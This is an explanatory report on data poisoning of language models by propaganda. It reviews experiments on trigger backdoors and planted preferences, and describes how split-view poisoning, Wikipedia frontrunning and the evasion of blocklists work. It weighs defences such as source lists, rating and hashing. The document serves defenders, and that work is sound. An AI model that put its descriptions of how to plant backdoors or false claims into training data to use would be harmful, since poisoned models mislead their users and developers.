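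Applying the 250-document figure to a current model such as Olmo 3 is an extrapolation, because Olmo 3's training mix, at 5.9 trillion tokens, is about 23 times as large as the biggest corpus in the experiment. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching behaviour. Souly and colleagues also left open whether behaviour planted in pretraining would outlast post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, later found that it could. Among models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, it did so more often in the larger ones.

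In an earlier experiment, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues measured poison as a share of the text. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisonous. That is 100 million tokens, more than 200 times what Souly and colleagues used. Three of the four attacks they tried had measurable effects after post-training, but an attempt to make models comply with harmful requests did not. When they repeated the gibberish attack with less poison, it clearly persisted at 0.001% (a million tokens) but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). This roughly agrees with the results of Souly and colleagues, whose attack failed with about 170,000 tokens and worked with 420,000.

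### Planted preferences without a trigger

One of the four attacks is closer to propaganda because it has no trigger. Zhang and colleagues wrote imaginary conversations in which an assistant always favoured one product over another or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as whether Texas is larger than California. After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted answers more than clean models did. But the team tested this only at 0.1% of tokens, which is about a million tokens for each of 100 comparisons, or roughly 2,000 articles of 500 tokens. The measure was also lenient towards the attack, because it counted a model as failing if it assigned a higher probability to the planted answer than to the alternative, even if it would have written neither.

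Graf and colleagues used a similar test with much smaller amounts of planted text. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, with one pair of companies in each run. They then checked how often a model rated the favoured company's answer as more probable on 20 questions held back from training. After pretraining with 0.1% planted tokens, the 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the planted answer 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model, a difference of 19 points. When they then trained both models to follow instructions using clean examples, the difference shrank to 2.6 points, which could be noise with so few test questions.

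With a hundredth as much poison, 0.001% of the corpus, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers still shifted by 11.2 points before post-training and 2.3 afterwards. The results also hint that, for preferences too, the number of planted tokens may matter more than their share of the corpus. The 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% poison and the 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% both received somewhat under 300,000 planted tokens. Before post-training, their answers shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points, despite the tenfold difference in share. This comparison is only suggestive because the models also differ in size, but it is a reason not to dismiss a small percentage of planted text just because the rest of the corpus is huge.

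Post-training removed more of the effect in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift at the highest poison rate, and the two largest kept less than 15%. This is the opposite of the trend that Hu and colleagues found for triggers. A likely reason is that clean post-training contains many ordinary questions and answers, which can weaken a general habit of favouring one company, but no examples of the trigger, so it doesn't teach the model to change its response to the trigger. The format of the planted text also mattered. Text laid out as a conversation left a shift of 2.6 points in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, whereas the same kind of claim without speaker labels, which news articles also lack, left none.

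The smallest dose that the 1.3-billion-parameter model received in these training runs was 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments of about 50 tokens each. Based on the survival estimate, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments on sites across the web for that many to survive. In this experiment, that dose produced a shift of 2.3 points on a question about car or aircraft brands. The estimate of posts needed does not apply to an attacker who controls whole websites, because an article can be much longer than a comment and no moderator will delete it.

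### From 250 documents to 250 articles

Souly and colleagues found that 250 malicious documents could train a model to produce gibberish after a trigger, a phrase that almost never occurs in normal text. DFRLab cites this finding as evidence that 250 malicious documents can "compromise the answers of even very large" models, but the experiment doesn't show that 250 propaganda articles can change a model's answers about a war or an election. The main reason is that the billions of tokens of clean training text contained no examples of the trigger followed by normal text. For a well-covered subject, the training text also includes true accounts that contradict a false claim. A bigger corpus contains more of those accounts, so the number of false articles needed should grow with it.

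The effect of planted articles depends on how many accurate articles cover the same subject. Suppose, as a simplification, that a language model gives competing answers in proportion to how often each appears in its training data. If 250 articles say that fuel has contaminated Halvik's water and 25,000 say that the water is clean, the model would give the false answer about 1% of the time. If only 10 articles say the water is clean, it would give the false answer about 96% of the time.

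Real models don't follow this rule exactly. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes small models trained on problems that each appeared once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. If the models had matched frequencies, they would have favoured the right answer half the time. A model with 86 million parameters favoured it 59% of the time when the errors were random, though models with 26 million or fewer did no better than chance. According to the paper, this advantage may disappear when the errors are consistent with each other. A disinformation campaign produces consistent errors because it repeats the same story on every site, whereas unconnected people tend to make different mistakes.

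Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, measured the balance between true and false text directly. They took finished models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and continued training them on statements about 52 simple facts, such as which animal runs fastest. Some of the statements were true and the rest gave one fixed wrong answer, in styles that ranged from encyclopedia entries to forum posts. The models gave the planted answer:

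| False share of the statements | Planted answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives the figure of over 55% for all shares of false statements from 50% upwards, but the detailed results show it only from 90%. These percentages are not comparable to the poison rates above, because the corpus contained only statements about the disputed facts. A 10% share here means that one in ten statements about a fact was false, not that 10% of the web was. On this reading, the experiment is somewhat reassuring for defenders, because false statements mostly did not prevail when they were in the minority.

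However, one of its findings fits poorly with the competition argument. The well-known facts shifted more than the specialised ones, although the models had presumably seen the well-known facts far more often in pretraining. Churina and colleagues don't establish why. True text may protect a model mainly when the model trains on it at about the same time as the false text. Thousands of accurate pages from early in training would then offer less protection than their number suggests.

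A small number of real disinformation texts can also be enough to change a model's answers under the right conditions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used Facebook posts that falsely claimed more than 180 people had been arrested for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The researchers continued training a model on 100 passages from the posts, mixed into neutral text, then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, mostly with prompts that did not mention arson. The model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text alone and 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts.

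The 100 passages totaled only about 4,500 tokens, far fewer than in any of the pretraining experiments. But they made up 1.76% of the additional training text, about 11,000 times the 250 documents' share of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model. They were also among the last things the model trained on, as in the experiment with Chinese state media, and no post-training followed. A developer who regularly updates a model with a small batch of recent news is closer to this situation than one who trains a new model on the whole web.

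Other work points to higher numbers. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), false facts typically took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, and the least plausible facts needed more. Those models, too, had finished pretraining. The main results fit together better when they stand beside the amounts behind them:

| Experiment | Planted tokens | Share of training tokens | Behaviour | Result |
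|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Gibberish after a trigger | Learned; post-training not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues, up to 7 billion | 1 million | 0.001% | Gibberish after a trigger | Outlasted post-training |
| Zhang and colleagues, up to 7 billion | 100 million, over 100 comparisons | 0.1% | Biased or false comparisons | Outlasted post-training |
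| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion | 52 million | 0.1% | Preference for one company | 19 points, then 2.6 after post-training |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion | 520,000 | 0.001% | Preference for one company | 11.2 points, then 2.3 after post-training |
| Tian and Rizoiu, continued training | about 4,500 | 1.76% | False story about arson | In 15 of 36 answers; no post-training |

None of these experiments shows how many articles a propagandist needs. That would require pretraining a large model on a realistic corpus with a fixed number of false news articles and a varying number of true ones. Until someone does this, 250 is neither a safe limit nor a known danger point for false claims.

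### Where true accounts are scarce

If competition is the main protection, defenders should look first at subjects with little of it, such as data voids. DFRLab argues that the false story of American biological laboratories in Ukraine can have a disproportionate effect because non-Russian outlets have written so little on the subject. An attacker can also invent a subject, such as a scandal in Halvik. Nobody will have already published articles denying it, so the first few false pages may have no opposition.

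Small languages have the same problem across many subjects at once. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined an Olmo model at six points during training and found that it was more likely to recall a fact correctly if the fact appeared more often in the data. This pattern emerged early and held in each language. A fact with thousands of mentions in English may have only a handful in Latvian, and Graf and colleagues note that planted text can more easily saturate a language that has few pages. English sources help only partly. When Churina and colleagues trained models on false English statements and questioned them in Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers, but their answers shifted more towards unclear ones than towards the planted one. This suggests that knowledge transfers imperfectly between languages, which would apply to corrections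 as well as falsehoods.

New events are vulnerable to planted text for a short time. Common Crawl collected its November 2025 archive between the 6th and the 19th. If a false report appeared on the 5th and the first thorough investigation on the 20th, the archive could contain the report but not the investigation. Later crawls would add accurate coverage, but a model whose training data ended with the November archive would not be trained on it.

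When news publishers block AI crawlers, they also reduce the amount of reporting in training data that could offset planted text. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) checked the crawler instructions of 3,668 news outlets and found that 58.0% of politically neutral outlets blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. An outlet's political label doesn't establish how accurate it is, and OpenAI can license some of the missing articles. Smaller developers who depend on open crawls can't, so their data may lack the articles most likely to contradict a false story.

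### Shares of pages, tokens and topics

The estimated share of planted text depends heavily on the total it is compared with. DFRLab found 40,000 English Pravda pages in Common Crawl, about 0.002% of one monthly crawl. But most pages in a crawl are not in English, and filters remove many of the rest. According to Li and colleagues, the filtered dataset FineWeb kept around 200 million English pages from a typical crawl between 2013 and 2020. If every Pravda page survived similar filtering, the share would be 0.02%, about ten times as high. At an assumed 500 tokens per article, the pages contain 20 million tokens, or 0.0003% of a corpus as large as Olmo 3's.

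All three figures describe the same pages, and only the last can stand next to the poison rates in the experiments, which are shares of tokens. Mixing the units leads to serious errors. The 0.13% from HalfLife looks like the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues tested, but it is the chance that one attempted page gets through, while theirs is a share of all the training text. To convert one into the other, a defender needs three more numbers:

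poison rate = attempted pages × chance of survival × planted tokens per page ÷ tokens in the corpus.

If an attacker tries to plant a 50-token comment on each of a million pages, and each attempt has a 0.13% chance of surviving, about 67,000 planted tokens would reach the corpus. That is roughly 0.000001% of 5.9 trillion tokens, assuming that training uses each page once. If the quality classifier rates some of those pages highly and the developer repeats them seven times, those pages would contribute seven times as many planted tokens.

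The total also doesn't show how the planted text is divided between subjects. Pravda's 40,000 pages cover thousands of stories, so most individual claims probably appear on few of them. The whole collection has nearly 50 times as many tokens as the planted text in the 250-document experiment, but the text repeating any one claim may have far fewer. A claim repeated on 30 pages could still dominate its subject if only five accurate pages exist, because it would then account for 86% of the relevant pages. A developer can find such cases by searching the corpus for a known false claim and counting the pages that repeat it and the pages that contradict it.

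## Choosing which sources to admit

A developer can keep out some planted text by choosing which websites to take text from, before any software reads a page. This control takes the least effort because it needs only a list of domain names, and it leaves less planted text for later stages to catch. But it is crude because it filters by publisher rather than by article, so it misses false stories that spread to admitted sites.

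Developers usually start with an open crawl, which covers the widest range of subjects and languages but also lets in any competently made propaganda site. For more protection, they can exclude known hostile sites, admit only approved ones, buy archives from publishers, or keep everything and train more heavily on the better sources.

### Exclusion lists

Hostile domains supply a minute share of English pages, so adding them to the spam blocklist removes almost no English text. The domain names of the best-known networks are easy to find. CheckFirst tracks the Pravda network's 88 sites, and the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) on the EU's ban on Russian media link to domain lists from regulators in Lithuania, Austria and other countries. The Commission warns that these lists are not exhaustive.

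The drawbacks grow if the list also covers overt state media. Dropping every state outlet would remove few English pages but, by Li and colleagues' counts, more than a sixth of those in Uyghur. Losing that much text may make a model write worse Uyghur, so the developer has to decide how much slant to accept for the sake of fluency.

Blocklists can miss outlets that move to new addresses. 24tv.ua, a Ukrainian news site, describes "clone domains" that carry material from the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik under fresh names, and European sites that repeat the two outlets' stories within hours. Internet providers in the EU have had to block sanctioned outlets since 2022, yet the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, found most of the websites still reachable, according to United24 Media's *Despite EU Sanctions, Kremlin Propaganda Remains Online Across Europe, Investigation Finds*.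 AI developers have one advantage over internet providers: they can apply today's list to last year's crawl, so identifying a site late still helps if it happens before the training run.

### Allow-lists and licences

An allow-list blocks every new domain until someone approves it, which keeps out the *Halvik Courier* and its clones. Ukrainian civil-society groups already publish "White Lists" of accurate media channels, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

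Allow-lists limit coverage. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages, and dropped every site that forbids AI crawlers. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well shrank the remaining text by only about 4%, so an allow-list of just those publishers would have kept about 4% of that text. A usable list for pretraining must also cover universities, companies, forums and hobby sites, and it needs reviewers who can read every language. It would probably still omit the anonymous Halvik resident with the accurate water tests. Allow-lists suit a narrow collection, such as recent news, better than a whole corpus.

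A licensed archive is an allow-listed source covered by a contract. The publisher delivers the text directly, without reader comments, and can pass on corrections. Some publishers now request payment automatically. In July 2026, 10.9% of sites that disallowed OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, answered its requests with a "payment required" code, according to HasData's *The AI Crawler Block Index* (2026). HasData sells web-scraping tools, so it has an interest in the subject.

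Licences are expensive, and publishers in small languages have less to sell. A newspaper's archive can also include sponsored articles, copy from foreign state news agencies, and reports that repeated a fake before anyone had exposed it.

### Weighting by source rating

Developers can weight sites instead of simply admitting or excluding them. If a site has a weight of 0.1, training uses about a tenth of its pages, so a mistaken rating does less damage than a mistaken exclusion. But most websites have no rating, so the developer must choose a default weight for them. A low default penalises obscure honest sites, much as an allow-list does, but raising it admits more pages from a disinformation contractor's newest domains.

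Sources can be scored automatically, but the scores are open to manipulation. *Data Provenance*, a short guide from the US research organisation RAND, lists citation counts and institutional affiliation among the signals of a trustworthy source. Wikipedia already links to Pravda's sites, so a score that counted citations could give those sites more weight. Some researchers instead show the model a label for each source during training and let it learn how much to rely on each one.

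### What an exclusion list leaves behind

The Halvik story shows how far each policy goes. Suppose a crawl contains 450 pages about the town's water after deduplication (all the figures in this example are invented). The *Courier* and five sister sites carry the false story on 300 pages. Another 120 false pages are elsewhere:

- 40 on mirror sites that the contractor registered last month
- 50 on blogs and aggregators
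- 20 in regional newspapers that quoted the story
- 10 on established news sites that ran it as a paid press release

The remaining 30 pages are accurate, with 24 in regional newspapers and 6 on local blogs.

| Policy | False pages | Accurate pages | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open crawl | 420 | 30 | 93% |
| Exclude the network's six domains | 120 | 30 | 80% |
| Exclude them and give mirrors, blogs and aggregators a weight of 0.1 | 39 | 24.6 | 61% |
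| Admit only established news sites | 30 | 24 | 56% |
| Admit only those sites and drop paid press releases | 20 | 24 | 45% |

The exclusion list removes 71% of the false pages, but the false share falls only from 93% to 80% because so few accurate pages exist. If the model gave answers in proportion to their frequency, it would still repeat the story four times out of five. No rule about domains can remove the last 20 false pages without also removing newspapers that are usually right, so the developer would have to examine those pages one by one.

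Real exclusions also let copied text through. In FineWeb-Edu, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 consecutive words or tokens with a *New York Times* article. After Fan and colleagues removed the sites that forbid AI crawlers, including the newspaper's own, the rate fell by only a quarter, to 0.267%. Some of the remaining matches may be common quotations, but the researchers inspected them and found that many came from republished articles. Exclusions would probably miss a larger share of Chinese state text, since most of the copies that Waight and colleagues found were outside known government and news domains.

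### Publishers that keep crawlers out

Publishers make some of these choices, because they can disallow AI crawlers in their robots.txt files. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the files of 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 misinformation sites. The labels came from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), an organisation that rates news sites for political bias and factual accuracy. Of the reputable sites, 60.0% disallowed at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023. Only 9.1% of the misinformation sites did so.

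For training data, the most important crawler is Common Crawl's. In May 2025, 48.3% of the reputable sites and 3.1% of the misinformation sites blocked it. If a subject had 100 sites of each kind, all the same size, blocking at these rates would leave about 52 reputable and 97 misinformation sites open, raising the misinformation share from 50% to 65%. This is a rough upper estimate, because archives still hold pages from before the blocks and some blocked reporting enters the corpus when other sites republish it, as propaganda from excluded sites also does.

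The pattern is similar for the crawlers that fetch pages for chatbots' live answers. *LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) studied 8,082 news and media sites and found that highly factual outlets made up 54.5% of the sample but 85–97% of the sites blocking each of five AI platforms. The pool of sites open to ChatGPT and Perplexity became less factual and more right-leaning, while Gemini's pool hardly changed on either measure.

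Some developers also apply publishers' refusals to old crawls, removing pages that Common Crawl collected before the publisher objected. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Swiss team behind an open model did this and lost more text in English than in other languages.

Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with and without the opted-out sites. Removing those sites cut 8% of the tokens and slightly reduced the share of news and science, while slightly increasing that of personal blogs. Average scores on ten general tests were almost identical, at 42.5% with the sites and 42.8% without them. Removing the 1,158 news publishers as well gave 42.6%. But the model trained without the opted-out sites did worse on questions that contained deliberately altered facts. The researchers suggest that newspaper articles help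 a model resist such falsehoods. If so, general tests might not detect the damage that matters here. One comparison of small models can't establish this, and the test used altered facts about encyclopedia topics more than foreign propaganda.

Publishers' stated wishes about AI crawlers are also becoming harder to interpret. HasData found that the share of news publishers banning at least one AI crawler by name fell from 56.4% in July 2026 to 53.0% in September. Much of the fall came from a change at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. It had been writing AI bans into some customers' robots.txt files, then replaced the feature with one that existing customers must switch on. The bans disappeared from 118 sites in the sample, including Bellingcat and *Novaya Gazeta*, which both investigate the Russian government.

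Meanwhile, actual blocking of GPTBot increased. HasData sent requests under GPTBot's name, and news publishers served a page to 54.2% of them in July and 47.2% in September. The requests didn't come from OpenAI's IP addresses, so publishers may admit the real crawler more often.

### Wikipedia's judgements and commercial ratings

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have spent years publicly debating which sources to trust. The English edition lists several hundred frequently discussed sources, with a verdict on each and links to the debates behind it. Editors have deprecated RT and Sputnik, which means that articles should generally not cite them, and software warns anyone who tries. Some verdicts depend on the subject. For example, editors accept China's Xinhua agency for many facts, but not where the government has a motive for propaganda. Developers can use these verdicts free of charge to exclude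 or weight sources.

These verdicts, however, cover only what an encyclopedia should cite, and each language edition makes its own rules. An English list does not apply to the Russian and Ukrainian editions, which contain most of the links to Pravda. A site too new or too obscure for editors to have debated, such as the *Courier*, has no verdict.

The Wikimedia Foundation also sells a data service, Wikimedia Enterprise, which delivers Wikipedia articles with "credibility signals", including an estimate of how likely editors are to undo a change. A developer could hold back a suspicious revision until volunteers have looked at it, as some protection against edits timed to appear just before a data release. But the score predicts only whether editors will undo a change, so a falsehood that resembles a normal edit can still score well.

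Commercial firms offer ratings produced by larger staffs. NewsGuard, a US company, has journalists score news sites out of 100 on nine criteria. It sells the scores to AI developers, along with a machine-readable catalogue of false stories. Developers can use the catalogue to find false claims on reputable sites, which site ratings can't identify, but only after an analyst has written up the claim.

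NewsGuard also publishes audits of how often chatbots repeat falsehoods. One from 2025, cited by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, found false information in 28% of the responses from 11 leading models to prompts about known false claims. NewsGuard chooses the claims and sells a remedy for the failures it reports. The result may still be accurate, but a developer should test the product on independently chosen claims before paying for it.

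### Who decides what is hostile or false

Every list depends on the judgement of someone who may have a stake in the result. Governments can draw on intelligence that outsiders lack. The EU's diplomatic service sorts foreign channels into official, state-controlled and state-linked, a scheme that ISD used to audit chatbots' sources. Ownership and funding are enough to classify most channels in the first two groups, but linking a site to a state that denies involvement takes an investigation. The Brussels Times' *EU sanctions target Moscow-linked propaganda agency, hacker group* (2026) reports that the EU put the Social Design Agency and 24 people working for it on a sanctions list in November 2026. Such a list names people and companies, so someone must still work out which domains they run.

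Governments are also parties to the conflicts the propaganda is about. The European Federation of Journalists called the EU's 2022 ban on RT and Sputnik censorship and the wrong way to fight disinformation. The EU replied that the outlets were instruments of a war, and its General Court rejected RT France's challenge to the ban that July. In the United States, the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation in April 2025, accusing it of helping to censor Americans, so developers who relied on its findings now need another source.

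Private ratings have drawn similar accusations. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, soon to be chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, told four large technology companies that NewsGuard was part of a "censorship cartel". Critics on the right say that raters score conservative outlets lower for their opinions. NewsGuard says it applies the same published criteria to every site and contacts outlets before criticising them.

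Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of news-site ratings in 2023 and found that they largely agreed. One company's quirks are therefore unlikely to explain its scores, but raters with similar training could share a bias. The choice of rating scale also matters. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues acknowledge that Media Bias/Fact Check's labels involve subjective judgement and mostly cover English-language outlets.

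A developer can avoid part of the dispute by excluding sites that misrepresent their identity. The *Courier* pretends to be a local newspaper, and Doppelgänger's sites pretended to belong to real newspapers. Anyone can check evidence of this deception without judging the site's politics. The rule doesn't exclude RT, which is open about who owns it, so a developer who wants less of RT's text still has to judge its reliability. Publishing the list of excluded sites, with reasons and a way to appeal, would at least let outsiders find mistakes.

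### What EU law requires

Article 2f of the EU's main sanctions regulation on Russia forbids "operators" to broadcast content from listed outlets such as RT, or to help anyone else do so. *Case C-67/25* (2026) concerned three people suspected of posting RT videos on a donation-funded blog. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that the term covers anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making the content available to the public, whether or not the activity is economic. Global Sanctions' *European Court of Justice interprets ‘operator’ in Russia Reg 833 broadcast prohibition* (2026) notes that this differs from the Commission's earlier reading, which limited the term to commercial or professional activity. A university or non-profit developer therefore can't rely on being non-commercial to avoid the ban.

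The European Commission revised its guidance two weeks after the judgment. The guidance defines broadcasting as distributing content to an audience by any means and applies the ban to search engines and caching services. It doesn't mention AI training or chatbots, so whether the ban covers them is open to interpretation. The ban probably doesn't cover copying RT articles into a private training corpus, because this doesn't distribute them to an audience. Publishing a dataset that contains the articles does make them available to the public. The case for applying the ban is strongest for a chatbot that finds an RT story, links to it and quotes it, because a search engine does much the same. The Commission lets journalists use extracts to inform their audience objectively, and a chatbot that quotes RT to correct it might have a similar defence.

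In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, tested six chatbots by asking them for news from sanctioned Russian outlets. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied it, Gemini and Mistral's Vibe did so after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that some of the chatbots had first retrieved pages stating that the outlets were under sanctions. RSF wants the EU to investigate OpenAI and bring proceedings against the other companies. Meta AI's refusals show that a chatbot can comply with the sanctions, at least when a user directly requests news from a named outlet.

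Other Russian organisations are subject to asset freezes instead. The Commission argues that distributing content from media outlets under an asset freeze is also illegal, because it can earn the outlets money. In tests by the think tank Demos, five chatbots cited the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under EU and US sanctions, according to Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026).

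Enforcement is up to national authorities, and it isn't always obvious which one is responsible. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, says in *EU restrictive measures in response to situation in Ukraine* that it has no enforcement role, although several large American AI companies have their European headquarters there.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose some information about their sources, but not to exclude propaganda. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027. In the Commission's template, developers name the top 10% of the domains they crawled, by amount of content taken. Small companies name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

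Most domains in a large crawl supply only a few pages, so a site with tens of thousands, such as the English-language Pravda site, would probably appear on the domain list, while the *Courier*, with a few dozen, might not. The list covers only sites that the developer or its contractors crawled. A developer that downloads a large public dataset such as Common Crawl names the dataset but need not list the sites in it. For licensed archives, the developer states whether it has agreements with rightsholders but need not name them. An outsider can therefore use the summary to catch a developer that crawled a known propaganda site heavily, but not to show that a corpus is free of that site's text.

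## Proving that collected data has not been altered

A developer who chooses its sources well may still train on material those sources never published, because data can change between the day someone collects or lists it and the day a model is trained on it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured two such vulnerabilities, one in datasets that are only lists of links and the other in copies of sites that anyone can edit.

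### Lists of links

Many image datasets consist of web addresses with a caption for each image, because storing the images would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion images that would fill several hundred terabytes. Carlini and colleagues describe an attack they call *split-view poisoning*, in which an attacker buys an expired domain on such a list and changes its content, so that later users see something different from what the curator saw.

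At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M for no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. The researchers replaced only 1,000 in a local copy and trained a model on it, and the model misclassified the image they had chosen in 60% of trials. They also bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets, served no content from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have tampered with. They found no evidence that anyone had done so. The one suspicious domain in the dataset they examined most closely belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

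Older lists contain more dead domains. After the researchers warned the curators, six datasets added hashes of the image contents, including the four marked "added" here:

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Hashes of the images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | Yes, since version 1.2 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | Yes |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | No |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | Added |
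| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | Added |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | Added |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | Added |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | Only a kind that tolerates small changes |
| MMC4-FF, RefinedWeb, OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09–0.24% | No |

The last three came out after the first version of the paper, and their curators still left the hashes out.

These figures overstate the danger for language models. Most developers start from Common Crawl, which stores the pages themselves, so the new owner of an expired domain can change what later crawls collect but not the pages already archived. Among text datasets, only those that are lists of links are fully exposed to split-view poisoning.

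### Snapshots that catch a bad edit

Carlini and colleagues estimate that Wikipedia's editors undo about half of all vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. But an edit timed to appear just before a data release stays in that release for good. The researchers call this tactic *frontrunning*. Without making any edits themselves, they estimated from past snapshots and the public record of edits that well-timed changes could have entered the English snapshot for 6.5% of articles. The median for other languages was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%.

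The NSA, CISA and partner agencies repeat the 6.5% figure without stating its main assumption, that Wikipedia would neither block the accounts nor limit how fast they edit. In practice it would do both, so nobody could reach that share of the encyclopedia. The figure makes more sense as the average chance that one timed edit survives. That chance is still worrying, because a contractor with a single story about Halvik's water needs only one article and can try again at the next snapshot.

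Hashes can't detect this attack, since the snapshot is a faithful copy of a page that was briefly wrong. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying articles in random order over 24 hours, so that the attacker has to keep the edit live for longer. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, a bad edit has roughly a 2.5 in 24 chance of being live when its article is copied, which protects about 89.5% of articles. The remaining 10.5% is more than the paper's estimate of 6.5% with no defence, but the 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate and the 10.5% is a rough average, so comparing them doesn't show how much randomising would help.

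Holding the snapshot for just a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release looks better. It would catch about 90% of vandalism. It works less well for articles with little activity and for small languages, where a bad edit can go unnoticed for weeks.

Wikimedia has since changed its exports, though apparently not for this reason. In January 2026 it stopped releasing mid-month partial updates, leaving one release a month, and introduced a new export system that it described as more stable, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a task on its public tracker. The agencies' reference to "twice-monthly snapshots" is therefore out of date. An attacker now has fewer opportunities, but the timetable is still public. The database tables, for example, come out on the 1st, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's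 *SQL metadata files problem*. The file of current articles, which is the most convenient for training, stays on the old system.

Developers can apply a delay themselves without waiting for Wikimedia to add one. The full-history export contains earlier revisions with their dates, so a developer could take the latest version of each article that had gone unchallenged for a week.

### Hashes and stored copies

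When a dataset is distributed as a list of links, the basic control is to publish a hash of each file with its address, so that downloaders can discard any file that no longer matches its hash. The standard hash function is SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number.

Published hashes reveal altered data only if someone checks the downloaded files against them. PubFig and FaceScrub published hashes for years, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one per dataset could verify them. The researchers therefore added an optional hash check to img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. Users can still leave it off.

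A bigger problem is that hash checks also reject harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images that Conceptual Captions listed in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the rest. Anyone who kept only the matching images would have discarded 62% of those still available, even though nobody has found any tampering.

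Web pages change even more often, because menus, advertisements and lists of related stories differ from one visit to the next. A curator can avoid many false alarms by hashing only the extracted article text, but then every user needs exactly the same extraction software. *Perceptual hashes*, which give similar images similar values, tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design an altered image to match. Tolerating small changes would be riskier still for text, because deleting the word "not" from a sentence about Halvik's water would reverse its meaning.

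*Caleta* (2026), which describes a tool for checking model files, also points out that a hash is only as trustworthy as its source. Wikimedia's new exports come with a file of SHA-256 hashes instead of the older, weaker MD5 and SHA-1, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). An intruder who could replace an export on Wikimedia's server could probably replace the file of hashes beside it. But other organisations host copies of Wikimedia's data, and a developer who downloads from one of them can compare the copy with hashes from Wikimedia. An attacker would then have to break into both Wikimedia and the other host.

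Storing the content makes most of this unnecessary, because every user receives the same bytes and no domain owner can alter them. Carlini and colleagues call this the simplest defence against split-view poisoning, but consider it unrealistic for many datasets because of cost, privacy and copyright. A developer faces fewer obstacles in keeping a private copy than a curator does in keeping a public one. The developer can store pages exactly as the crawler received them and hash them on arrival to detect later tampering in its own storage.

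### One hash for a million documents

A list of hashes for a million documents takes up 32 megabytes and itself needs protection. A *Merkle tree* reduces the list to one hash. Software joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results. A million hashes become 500,000, then 250,000, and after 20 rounds a single hash remains, the *root*. Changing, adding or removing any document changes the root. An engineer who has both versions of the tree can find an altered document by following the mismatched hashes down from the root, which takes 20 steps instead of a million comparisons.

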